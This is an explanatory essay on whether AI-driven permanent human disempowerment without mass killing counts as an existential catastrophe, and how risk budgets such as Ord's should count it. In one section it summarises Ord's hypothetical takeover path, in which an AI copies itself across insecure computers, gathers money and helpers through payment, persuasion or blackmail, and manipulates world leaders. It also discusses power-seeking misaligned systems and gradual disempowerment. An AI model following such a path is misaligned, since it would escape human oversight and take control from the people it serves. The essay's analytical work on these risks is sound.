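# Permanent human disempowerment by AI without mass killing: whether it is an existential catastrophe and how to count it

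## The dispute: must an AI catastrophe work through existing weapons?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. Existential risk is the chance of such an event, and it includes extinction risk, the chance that no humans remain alive. Researchers often divide existential risk among causes such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, using a table called a risk budget that assigns percentage points to each. Donors and people choosing careers use risk budgets to compare problems, so a large error in an entry affects where money goes and what people work on.

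Some critics object to giving AI its own entry in risk assessments. They argue that software can only end the world through something else, such as a nuclear exchange, an engineered virus or a collapse of the food supply, and that assessors already have entries for those. The reply is that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could take permanent control of resources, institutions and the future by economic, political and persuasive means, with most people still alive. An entry for nuclear war or pandemics would not cover that outcome.

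### Ord's table of 2020

The best-known risk budget comes from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each of a list of causes would bring about an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. His main entries were these:

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
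| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Total, all causes | 1 in 6 | about 17 |

These are one person's judgments at one date. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said he had used the table to keep his own subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. He warned in the caption that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), thought even that margin looked narrow, and that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude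 might remain after years of work. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but he gave no new numbers.

Ord's 10 per cent figure for AI is the product of two guesses. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that humans would then fail to stay in charge of their future at 20 per cent. Deaths are not part of the calculation. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He said a badly misaligned system might keep humans around because they could be the most interesting thing within its reach, and he would still call the result an existential catastrophe. Wiblin had introduced the column as the chance of human extinction, which misdescribes the AI figure,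 its largest entry.

### The objection that AI risk runs through other threats

Matt Boyd, a New Zealand researcher on catastrophic risk, stated the objection clearly in a comment on 80,000 Hours' profile of nuclear weapons, one of the problems it considers most pressing. He wrote that "many (most?) pathways from AI risk to extinction lead via other GCRs" (global catastrophic risks), and gave as examples pandemics, nuclear war, great-power war, global infrastructure failure and catastrophic failure of food production. He therefore recommended putting more resources into reducing those threats, as a hedge in case the effort to make AI safe fails. Vasco Grilo replied that essentially all the pathways "will have to flow through other more concrete pathways".

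Grilo added an argument about levels of description. Large language models are one kind of AI, AI is one use of computers, and computers, like everything else, consist of subatomic particles. Each category is broader than the last, so the risk assigned to it is larger. One can always get a bigger number by naming a more general cause, but that number is little help in deciding where to spend money. Grilo would rather compare specific interventions, which is sensible for a donor but does not settle whether the total is right.

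The worry about the total is double counting. Suppose an AI system designs a pathogen that kills everyone. An assessor who enters this event under both engineered pandemics and AI has counted the same deaths twice. If every AI catastrophe worked this way, the AI entry would add nothing, and a weapon-based budget, which counts AI only through the weapons or physical hazards it might use, would be complete. RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk from AI took a similar approach.

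Removing the AI entry from Ord's table lowers the total risk from 1 in 6 to about 9 per cent, or 1 in 11. Ord's figures are also hard to keep if one accepts Grilo's premise, because all the other entries together are smaller than the AI entry alone and so cannot already contain it. Either Ord's figure for AI is too high, or his figures for pandemics and the other risks leave out the catastrophes that AI would cause through them. (A threefold margin on every number would let the AI entry fit inside the others, but only if several of them moved a long way.) Grilo's premise therefore affects how big the risk is as well as how to label it.

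Existential catastrophes can be hard to label by cause. The forum essay *Existential Risk is a single category* points out that the usual definitions of existential risk refer only to outcomes, never to causes. In its example, a nuclear war leads to a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. There is no good answer to whether this belongs under nuclear weapons or bioterrorism, so the essay recommends asking instead how much each factor contributes to existential risk of any kind.

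Ord has a similar tool, which he calls a risk factor. He measures one by asking how far total existential risk would fall if it were removed from the coming century. He guessed that removing great-power war would reduce the total by about a tenth, or roughly 1 chance in 60. He told Wiblin and colleagues that contributions measured this way overlap and need not add up to the total. Boyd has described AI as a risk factor that sets off cascades through other dangers. Under this method, the same deaths can properly appear under both AI and pandemics, provided nobody adds the two figures together.

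But neither method resolves the disagreement. Whether an assessor adds up separate entries or measures overlapping contributions, AI will account for more of the risk if it can cause an existential catastrophe without a pandemic, war or famine.

### The reply, and Ord's early version of it

The reply requires two claims to be true. The first is that AI systems could take control without nuclear weapons, pathogens or any other threat the budget already lists. The second is that their control would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived it. If AI could take control peacefully but the result did not count as existential, the takeover might be a terrible political disaster, but it would not belong in this budget. If the result did count but AI could achieve it only by releasing a pathogen, much of the risk would already be counted under engineered pandemics.

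Boyd was writing about pathways to extinction, so he could be right about every one of them and the non-lethal case would remain open. Careless use of the word "doom" hides this distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who give odds on doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

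Ord's book makes an early and widely read version of the claim about means, and Nautilus published an extract as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord was responding to the idea that an AI would need robots to act in the world. In his illustration, a system far more intelligent than people spreads copies of itself across insecure computers, which makes it hard to destroy. It then gathers computing power, money and, finally, human helpers, whom it pays, persuades or blackmails. By this point it is roughly as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld. Ord noted that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet.

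The system then has to turn that strength into decisive power, and Ord lists several ways it might do so:

- take over most of the world's computers and run a vast number of cooperating copies
- use the computing power to make itself far more intelligent
- develop new weapons technologies or new economic technologies
- manipulate the leaders of major powers, through blackmail or the promise of future power
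- have the humans under its control use weapons of mass destruction against everyone else

Only the last of these uses weapons of mass destruction, though new weapons appear in one other place, as an alternative to economic technology. The remaining options work through computing, wealth and influence over leaders, and do not require the system to kill most of humanity.

Ord presented the path as one that people can understand, a lower bound on what a superior intelligence might manage, and he said that no AI system of 2020 could follow it. It shows that a takeover without mass killing is a coherent idea. But it gives no reason to think the economic or political options are likelier than the violent one, and he says little about the hardest step, which is turning great wealth or influence into power that nobody can take back. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, whom he cites as historical parallels,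 rose by using words to get other people to fight for them. A takeover could therefore do without nuclear weapons and pathogens and still rely on armies and police.

By 2024 Ord had doubts about how well the classical takeover scenario fitted the technology. In *The Precipice Revisited* he wrote that it did not directly apply to the leading systems, because they were now language models, which are not inherently agents. He still expected people to build agents out of language models, and they have. In October 2026 *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a CBS News article about a different scenario from Ord's, named new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI in its opening lines.

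### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

Ord's illustration is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power from humans. CBS News was reporting on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many separate acts of delegation and replacement, and no AI needs to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. These systems also cannot run without people, which tends to keep the systems roughly in line with what people want. As AI takes over human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.

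David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future without misalignment in the usual sense. Even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals, competition between firms and between states could be enough to push people aside.

An AI takeover is not necessarily deadlier than gradual disempowerment. A takeover can spare people, as Ord thought it might. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a slow process in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and threats to digital and biological security build up until society collapses irreversibly. Part of this scenario might well belong under an existing entry for biological risk. In its survey of terms, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) likewise treats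 the speed of a loss of control separately from whether AI systems actively undermine human control or people stop exercising oversight. An assessor has to consider deaths as a further, separate question.

The philosopher Adam Bales uses the word disenfranchisement for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disempowerment is permanent when humanity has also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the gradual route into three steps: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They insist that each step needs its own argument. A government that hands its tax system to an AI but can still replace the AI has only delegated a task.

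Critics of gradual disempowerment object most strongly to the last step. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse, whereas in the history of technology people have organised, resisted and changed course. This is a serious objection to the likelihood of a smooth decline, but it has less force against a sudden takeover, which might leave little time to organise. Jedlička also expects major social conflict to accompany the spread of AI, which complicates the non-lethal case because a struggle over control might turn violent.

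It is unclear how much of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers non-lethal outcomes. He wrote most about a system that seizes control, and mentioned "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" as another threat. MichaelA could not tell whether Ord included the slow slide in his AI estimate, considered it negligible or did not estimate it. Ord's separate entry for other human-made risks covers dystopias, and an AI-run dystopia could fall under either entry, so non-lethal outcomes could also be counted twice.

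Someone deciding whether to include permanent disempowerment in a risk budget therefore has several questions to answer, and their order matters because a firm "no" to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does the outcome meet the definition of an existential catastrophe? Definitions differ, and a death threshold, which counts an outcome only if a stated number or share of people die, would exclude it at once.
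2. Is the loss bad enough to stand beside extinction if people go on living well?
3. Could AI bring it about by economic, political and persuasive means, or does each of these routes depend on force after all?
4. Would it last? Some losses of power reverse within a generation. Lock-in, a state of affairs that stays in place for a very long time once established, is a much stronger condition.
5. What do existing estimates leave out, especially those that count only weapons or deaths?
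6. What number can an assessor defend for the non-lethal share, the part of an existential risk estimate that comes from outcomes in which most people survive?

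## Decide whether the outcome meets the definitions of existential catastrophe

### Which loss is meant

People can lose power in one way without losing it in every way. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of loss, starting from two senses of the word power. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A party has power to act if it has the means to achieve its aims, such as money or technology. Anyone who gains illegitimate power over people disempowers them, but gaining power to act need not take anything from anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and patients benefit too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to act, because money and technology help with almost any goal. Powerful AI therefore does not by itself imply that humans lose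 power, and anyone who argues that it would lead to this has to explain how.

Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach does not dominate them. An AI system that directed people for its own ends probably would dominate them. People are incapacitated when they can no longer make good lives for themselves by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful.

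Under disenfranchisement, the third form, humanity would lose its influence over civilisation but could keep almost everything else. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Life on Earth might be very good, but humans would have no part in most of what happened. Disempowerment without mass killing is disenfranchisement of this sort once people have no realistic way to reverse it. It need not involve incapacitation, but it would probably involve domination in a weak sense, because AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces could order people about even if they never did.

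Bales thinks AI systems would dominate people in that weak sense if they were numerous, highly capable and in control of crucial military and economic systems. To actually exercise domination, they would have to be strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to gain something from human labour or to fear human resistance. Bales calls this range of power the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. A system far above it would have little reason to give people orders. Force would also have to work better than trade, and Bales points out that countries often find it cheaper and safer to trade than to fight.

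Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on the AI systems' goals. A trading system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. Bales describes open-ended goals like this as broadly scoped. AI systems with such goals might leave people without enough to live well if they could take nearly all resources, and people would lose their say in civilisation if the systems had enough power to direct it as a whole. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment need "extremely strong forms of AI empowerment", and he regards the arguments for expecting that much AI power as speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

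This conclusion applies to takeovers, the only route Bales examines in detail. He sets aside the possibilities that a group of people uses AI to seize power or that the world becomes too complex for people to steer. He also notes that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. This is roughly how gradual disempowerment would work, so someone who finds broadly scoped goals implausible has a reason to doubt takeover but little reason to doubt gradual disempowerment.

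Persuasion is a borderline case. Bales does not call it disenfranchisement when AI systems shape what people believe and want but people still make the decisions themselves, though he thinks this raises similar issues. An assessor who wants to count such cases has to define human influence so that it excludes choices produced by AI persuasion.

### How the definitions developed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He based the definition on how many people a risk affects and how badly. He calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Existential risks are the terminal risks that face all of humanity. Death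 and life imprisonment are both terminal for one person, as permanent enslavement is for a whole people. The concept has therefore covered loss of freedom as well as loss of life from the beginning.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, which refer to "posthumanity", a future stage of civilisation whose members have far greater capacities than present humans:

- bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster
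- crunches, in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity
- shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value

Of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, only the bangs require extinction. One bang is a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. The shrieks include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the wrong goals, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose its own values on the world. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability". Gradual disempowerment has most in common with the whimpers, although the whimper he worked out in detail was driven by evolutionary competition. He warned that choices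 made soon might put civilisation on a track it could not later leave.

An assessor who counts only deaths is thus leaving out AI outcomes that Bostrom included when he first defined the category.

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the later versions of the wording. Bostrom's better-known 2013 definition requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life to be premature, and gives the alternative as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the four classes with new ones: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a form that is bad and cannot be fixed; and subsequent ruination, in which good prospects at maturity are later lost for ever. A comfortable human population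 under AI rule would fall under stagnation if the AI held technology back, and under flawed realisation if the AI built an advanced civilisation around worthless goals.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says this can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by who wants them: nobody, a few people who enforce them on the rest, or most of the people living in them. The last kind matters here because people who had prospered under AI rule might well want it to continue.

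A future can be "terrible" in Ord's sense without misery. One of his examples of a dystopia that people might choose is a world that never recognises some serious injustice and so perpetuates it. He also holds that merely keeping civilisation in its current state forever would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child does not suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what its life could have been. Ord does not specify exactly how much potential must be lost, but he insists that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would put "the vast majority" in the definition and treat smaller permanent losses as a separate category, which could still be very important.

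Ord dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no return. His estimates for the next hundred years cover catastrophes that pass that point within the century, even if their worst effects come later. For gradual disempowerment, that point would be when the last realistic means of regaining control disappears. This may happen long after people first hand decisions to AI but well before anyone regrets doing so.

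### From potential to expected value

Potential is hard to measure. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say it isn't one, since people have every reason to avoid such a regime, but calling it one becomes strange if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent. The paper therefore defines an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If humanity escapes against the odds, the escape is an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the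 future, and it makes up for the earlier catastrophe.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar position by asking what "potential" could mean. It might mean the value of the best future still possible. In that case, a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would not reduce humanity's potential, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, since physics allows a tiny chance that random fluctuations would reassemble humanity. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course of action. But many of the catastrophes that worry people are ones in which humanity fails to do this, and this definition assumes that it succeeds. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes most sense as another word for expected value, and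 that it is less confusing to say "expected value".

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys much of humanity's expected value, measured against the loss from immediate and painless extinction. A takeover counts if it permanently destroys most of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves added permanence to exclude a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people who all die within a century, after which life returns to normal. The total loss in that case might be as large as in extinction, but it would not last.

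Greaves's own examples mostly involve fewer people or worse lives, but she allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could qualify. This matters for disempowerment because a rich and healthy population might have lost only control over its future.

Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe more descriptively, as any of three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent human disempowerment. Humanity is disempowered in this sense when it "permanently loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory" and every realistic way of restoring it. They say this could happen even if people survive and prosper. The three endpoints can overlap and do not form a scale of severity. Survivors might be able to rebuild after a catastrophe that killed an extraordinary number of people, while a large, healthy population might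 remain permanently powerless.

The definitions still require some value judgements. To class disempowerment as existential under these definitions, one must show that the loss is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent. People need institutions through which they can challenge important decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they do not need to supervise every decision or understand every machine.

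### Four worlds tested against the definitions

Four invented worlds show where the definitions agree and where they part. In all of them most people live through the change.

In the first case, AI systems direct civilisation permanently. People are numerous, healthy and rich, but have no say in how it is run. The second case is the same, except that people regain full control after 50 years. In the third, a small group of humans uses AI to rule everyone else permanently. In the fourth, AI systems direct a flourishing civilisation. These systems can feel, and most people would admire their values on reflection. Humans live on comfortably as a minority without a say.

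| Definition | Prosperous people with no say | The same for 50 years | Permanent rule by a few humans through AI | AI successors with admirable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction only | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | Yes, if most of the potential good is lost | No | Yes, if the rulers' values are bad or narrow | No |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, if most of the potential good is lost | No, in hindsight | Yes, if it leaves little of value | No |
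| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Yes, if a large fraction of expected value is lost | Yes at the takeover, if escape looked unlikely | Yes, if a large fraction of expected value is lost | No, if people value what the successors achieve |
| Greaves, 2023 | Yes, if a large fraction of expected value is lost | Unclear | Yes, if a large fraction of expected value is lost | No |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, as worded |

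Under every definition except extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI can be an existential catastrophe even if people remain prosperous. Only Sienicki and Sienicki define the endpoint as the loss of influence itself. The other non-extinction definitions depend on how much value is lost, so AI rule that produced a wonderful future would not qualify. The size of any entry in a risk budget depends on whether AI rule would be bad.

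Definitions differ on the 50-year world because some depend on how things turned out and others on how things stood at the time. Bostrom mentioned a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as an example of a horrible event that is not existential because humanity could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki are just as firm that a finite loss of control does not suffice. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the answer depends on the chance of escape when the AI took over. Greaves's position is less clear. Her word "permanent" seems to exclude a regime that ended, but she also says one might describe an unlikely escape from dictatorship as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. An assessor can avoid the problem by estimating the chance that humans lose control and never regain it, and recording temporary losses separately.

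Rule by a few humans is a clear candidate for existential catastrophe under the value-based definitions. Bostrom, Greaves, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord all use a totalitarian world government as an example. Such rule isn't disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which requires humans to have lost the deciding role entirely, because even one dictator's whims would be a form of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki refer to "humanity" losing influence but don't specify how influence must be spread among people. A dictatorship that runs on AI can therefore be an existential catastrophe without being an AI takeover. A risk budget needs to list it separately or note which entry includes it, so that nobody counts it twice.

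### Humans, or intelligent life from Earth

Whether the world of admirable successors is an existential catastrophe depends on whose future the definition is about. Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life", and AI built on Earth fits that description at least as well as a distant biological descendant of humans does. Ord wrote "humanity", but Greaves notes that he meant it as shorthand for something like Bostrom's phrase. Someone who reads only Ord's short definition and takes "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* will reach a verdict that Ord did not intend.

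Greaves defends the broader reading. She argues that humans are special, from an impartial point of view, because they are intelligent and have an unusually high capacity for well-being. If beings with the same properties replaced humans as the dominant species, that need not be a catastrophe. In her view, even replacement by AI that cannot feel anything need not be one, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Her extinction-based definition therefore refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

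The wording matters most if humans eventually die out, perhaps because they have fewer and fewer children while AI systems inherit their civilisation. There are two cases to consider:

| Who inherits after humans die out | "Humanity" read as *Homo sapiens* | "Earth-originating intelligent life" | Greaves's "intelligent, sentient life" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can feel and builds a good civilisation | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
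| AI that cannot feel and creates nobody who can | Catastrophe | Not extinction, if such AI counts as life, but a loss of desirable potential | Extinction |

One of Ord's examples of a dystopia that people might bring about deliberately is replacing humanity with machines that cannot feel. That would be an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. So the definitions differ only over successors that are worth having, and nobody can yet say how likely those are or how to recognise them.

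Bales adds that if AI systems with moral status already shared a civilisation with humans and greatly outnumbered them, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. It would not follow that people today, who can still decide whether to create such systems, should regard that future as desirable. Sienicki and Sienicki assume for their purposes that biological extinction would also destroy humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who counts successors as carrying those prospects forward would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

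Two assessors who agree about every fact of the technology could still assign different probabilities to existential catastrophe, depending on whether they value human control for its own sake. An assessor who does can count the whole probability of permanent disempowerment, while one who accepts worthy successors must multiply that probability by the chance that AI rule would waste most of the future's value. If, for illustration, the chance of permanent disempowerment were 10 per cent and the chance that AI rule would be that wasteful were 60 per cent, the first assessor would count 10 per cent and the second 6 per cent.

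### A worked example with invented numbers

Greaves gives a test that anyone can apply once they have put values on the possible futures. An event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value under extinction)

where α is whatever one takes "a large fraction" to be. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent would be reasonable and so would 50 per cent.

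All the numbers that follow are made up. Give immediate, painless extinction a value of 0, and give humanity's future as it stands today an expected value of 100. An AI system then takes over. If it keeps control for good, the future will be worth 20: people live comfortably, but civilisation achieves little of what it might have. The evidence at the time gives people a 10 per cent chance of regaining control, which would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is

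0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

The loss is 72 out of 100, so the outcome is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent.

| Value of a future under AI rule | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Existential at 50%? | Existential at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 28 | 72 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 64 | 36 | No | No |

At the 50 per cent threshold, the takeover counts as long as a future under AI rule is worth less than about 44. At the 90 per cent threshold, a one-in-ten chance of recovery is enough to stop any takeover from counting, unless life under the AI would be worse than extinction. Choosing this threshold therefore nearly excludes non-lethal outcomes in advance, except those that are both close to worthless and close to inescapable.

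The same numbers apply to the world where AI rule ends after 50 years. If everyone could see that it would end then and do no lasting damage, the loss might be 1 out of 100, and nobody would call it existential. If recovery had seemed to have a one-in-ten chance, the takeover was an existential catastrophe when it happened, and regaining control raised the expected value from 28 back to 100.

Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a single history can contain two existential catastrophes. Suppose a takeover creates a regime that is worth nothing, with a 10 per cent chance of escape. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 10. Years later the last chance of escape disappears, and expected value falls from 10 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that both events are existential catastrophes, since each destroyed most of the value that remained. A risk budget should count this history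 once, so it should use the probability that at least one such catastrophe happens. Adding the probabilities of the separate events would overstate that probability.

The 10 per cent chance of recovery also has to be estimated from some body of evidence, and Greaves describes a relevant case that could easily arise with AI. A dictatorship takes over the world, and AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it within their lifetimes. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery only revealed it. But a definition that simply tracked how estimates change with new information would count the discovery itself as a catastrophe.

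Greaves proposes considering only what an event would bring about, and ignoring what it would reveal. Finding out that a dictatorship is permanent, for example, does not cause it to be permanent. An alternative is to use the objective chances of political events, the kind President Kennedy could estimate when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The chance of recovery could then be close to zero while everyone remains hopeful. Greaves mildly prefers probabilities based on the available evidence, because it is unclear which level of description would fix the objective chances. The choice could matter a lot for gradual disempowerment, since people might learn only much later that they had passed the point of no return.

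### Whose values the definitions contain

Catastrophic-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected in 2021 that the standard definitions look neutral but rest on one group's ethics. They call the dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach", which they say combines the hope that technology will transform humanity, the view that more happy lives make a better world, and a strong priority for the distant future. Most people have never agreed to those ideas. Someone who does not share them may see no catastrophe in a civilisation that stays on Earth and never builds anything grander. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how extinction and global catastrophes could happen from the ethics of which kinds of society are desirable.

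What counts as an existential catastrophe under the definition in Bostrom's 2002 paper depends very heavily on one's values. A contented human civilisation that lasted for as long as the Earth was habitable, but never became posthuman, would be a "crunch", one of the paper's categories of existential risk. If a desirable future also had to include as many as possible of the people now alive, Bostrom wrote, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would have died before it arrived. He said that this raised a deep problem about value, which he would not try to settle.

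Cotton-Barratt and Ord's earlier definition helps answer this objection, because in it "value" means "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". A person who cares about justice, tradition or self-government can use those in place of the number of happy lives. People who reject the techno-utopian picture may also still want the category of existential catastrophe. Greaves observes that some philosophers do not think human extinction would be enormously bad, and some do not think it would be bad at all, but that even they would probably regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. They would just need to compare it with something other than extinction to judge how bad it is.

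The reply works for the definition but is a less convincing defence of the numbers. "Whatever we care about" leaves open who "we" are, and an assessor who publishes a figure of 10 per cent has relied on somebody's values, usually their own. Readers cannot tell from the figure which values those were. This is a fair complaint against a table such as Ord's, even if his definition could accommodate other moral views.

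Greaves is not persuaded that a purely descriptive definition would avoid the difficulty. She reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen some advantages in one, because scientists often prefer to avoid openly moral language and because it behaves differently when people disagree about values. But she thinks it would move the disagreement rather than remove it. People with different ethics could agree on which events count as existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those events are, instead of agreeing on how bad an existential catastrophe is and disagreeing about which events count.

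Knowing where the disagreement is still helps with a risk budget, because an assessor can report two figures separately. The first is the probability that humanity permanently loses its influence over the future, which people with different values can discuss as a matter of fact. The second is how much of the future's value would be lost if that happened. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend, and it suits disempowerment particularly well because many people who have no interest in settling the galaxy do care about governing themselves.

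### What an extinction-only definition gains and loses

An assessor could instead count only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see merits in this because extinction is a natural place to draw the line and everybody understands it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. They recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, as does Convergence Analysis. People with opposed moral views can usually agree on whether humans are extinct. The assessor also doesn't need to decide how good life under AI rule would be, or choose a value for α.

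Even this definition needs refining. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. It must also exclude cases where humans evolve into a new species. Once it refers to intelligent, sentient life, it again raises some of the questions about successors.

An extinction-only budget would still include some of the risk from disempowerment, because disempowerment could lead to extinction later. People who want humanity to survive currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival. Bales notes that disenfranchisement by AI systems with no concern for human flourishing would remove that safeguard, making extinction more likely. But the budget would not include outcomes in which humans survived under AI rule indefinitely.

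Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example against the definition shows that counting only extinction can give a catastrophe the wrong cause and date, even when extinction does follow. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over, and after that extinction was only a matter of time. An extinction-only budget would attribute the catastrophe to the volcano and date it thousands of years too late, so an estimate for the century in which the regime seized power would omit it.

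## Judge whether the loss is bad enough if people live well

Most definitions of existential catastrophe include permanent disempowerment only if it destroys most of the future's value, which it might not do. The AI systems that took control could use the future well, or humans might have wasted it anyway. People living under those systems might also be comfortable enough that they hardly minded. Anyone who includes the outcome in a risk budget needs a reason to think that losing control means losing most of the future's potential value.

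### Carlsmith's final premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats this step as a separate premise. The report, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sets out the argument for AI risk in six premises. The fifth is that misaligned, power-seeking AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, so a reader can accept the first five and still reject the conclusion. Carlsmith thought the sixth premise 95 per cent likely if the others held, but admitted he hadn't thought about it very much.

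Carlsmith counts an event as existential if it drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He thinks disempowerment would do this unless one is optimistic about what misaligned systems would do with the future. Some people are optimistic because they expect all highly intelligent minds to end up wanting similar things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason, because greater intelligence won't make a system built to lose at chess want to win or to reduce poverty, even once it knows what people mean by "good".

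Intelligent agents might instead converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate, but the history of atrocities by intelligent, strategic humans gives him little comfort. He also thinks it unwise to rely on incentives to cooperate when the AI systems are much more powerful than people.

He mentions other grounds for optimism without examining them. AI systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence, get what they want, or share some human values. People who defend AI successors rely on these possibilities, so his argument for 95 per cent is incomplete.

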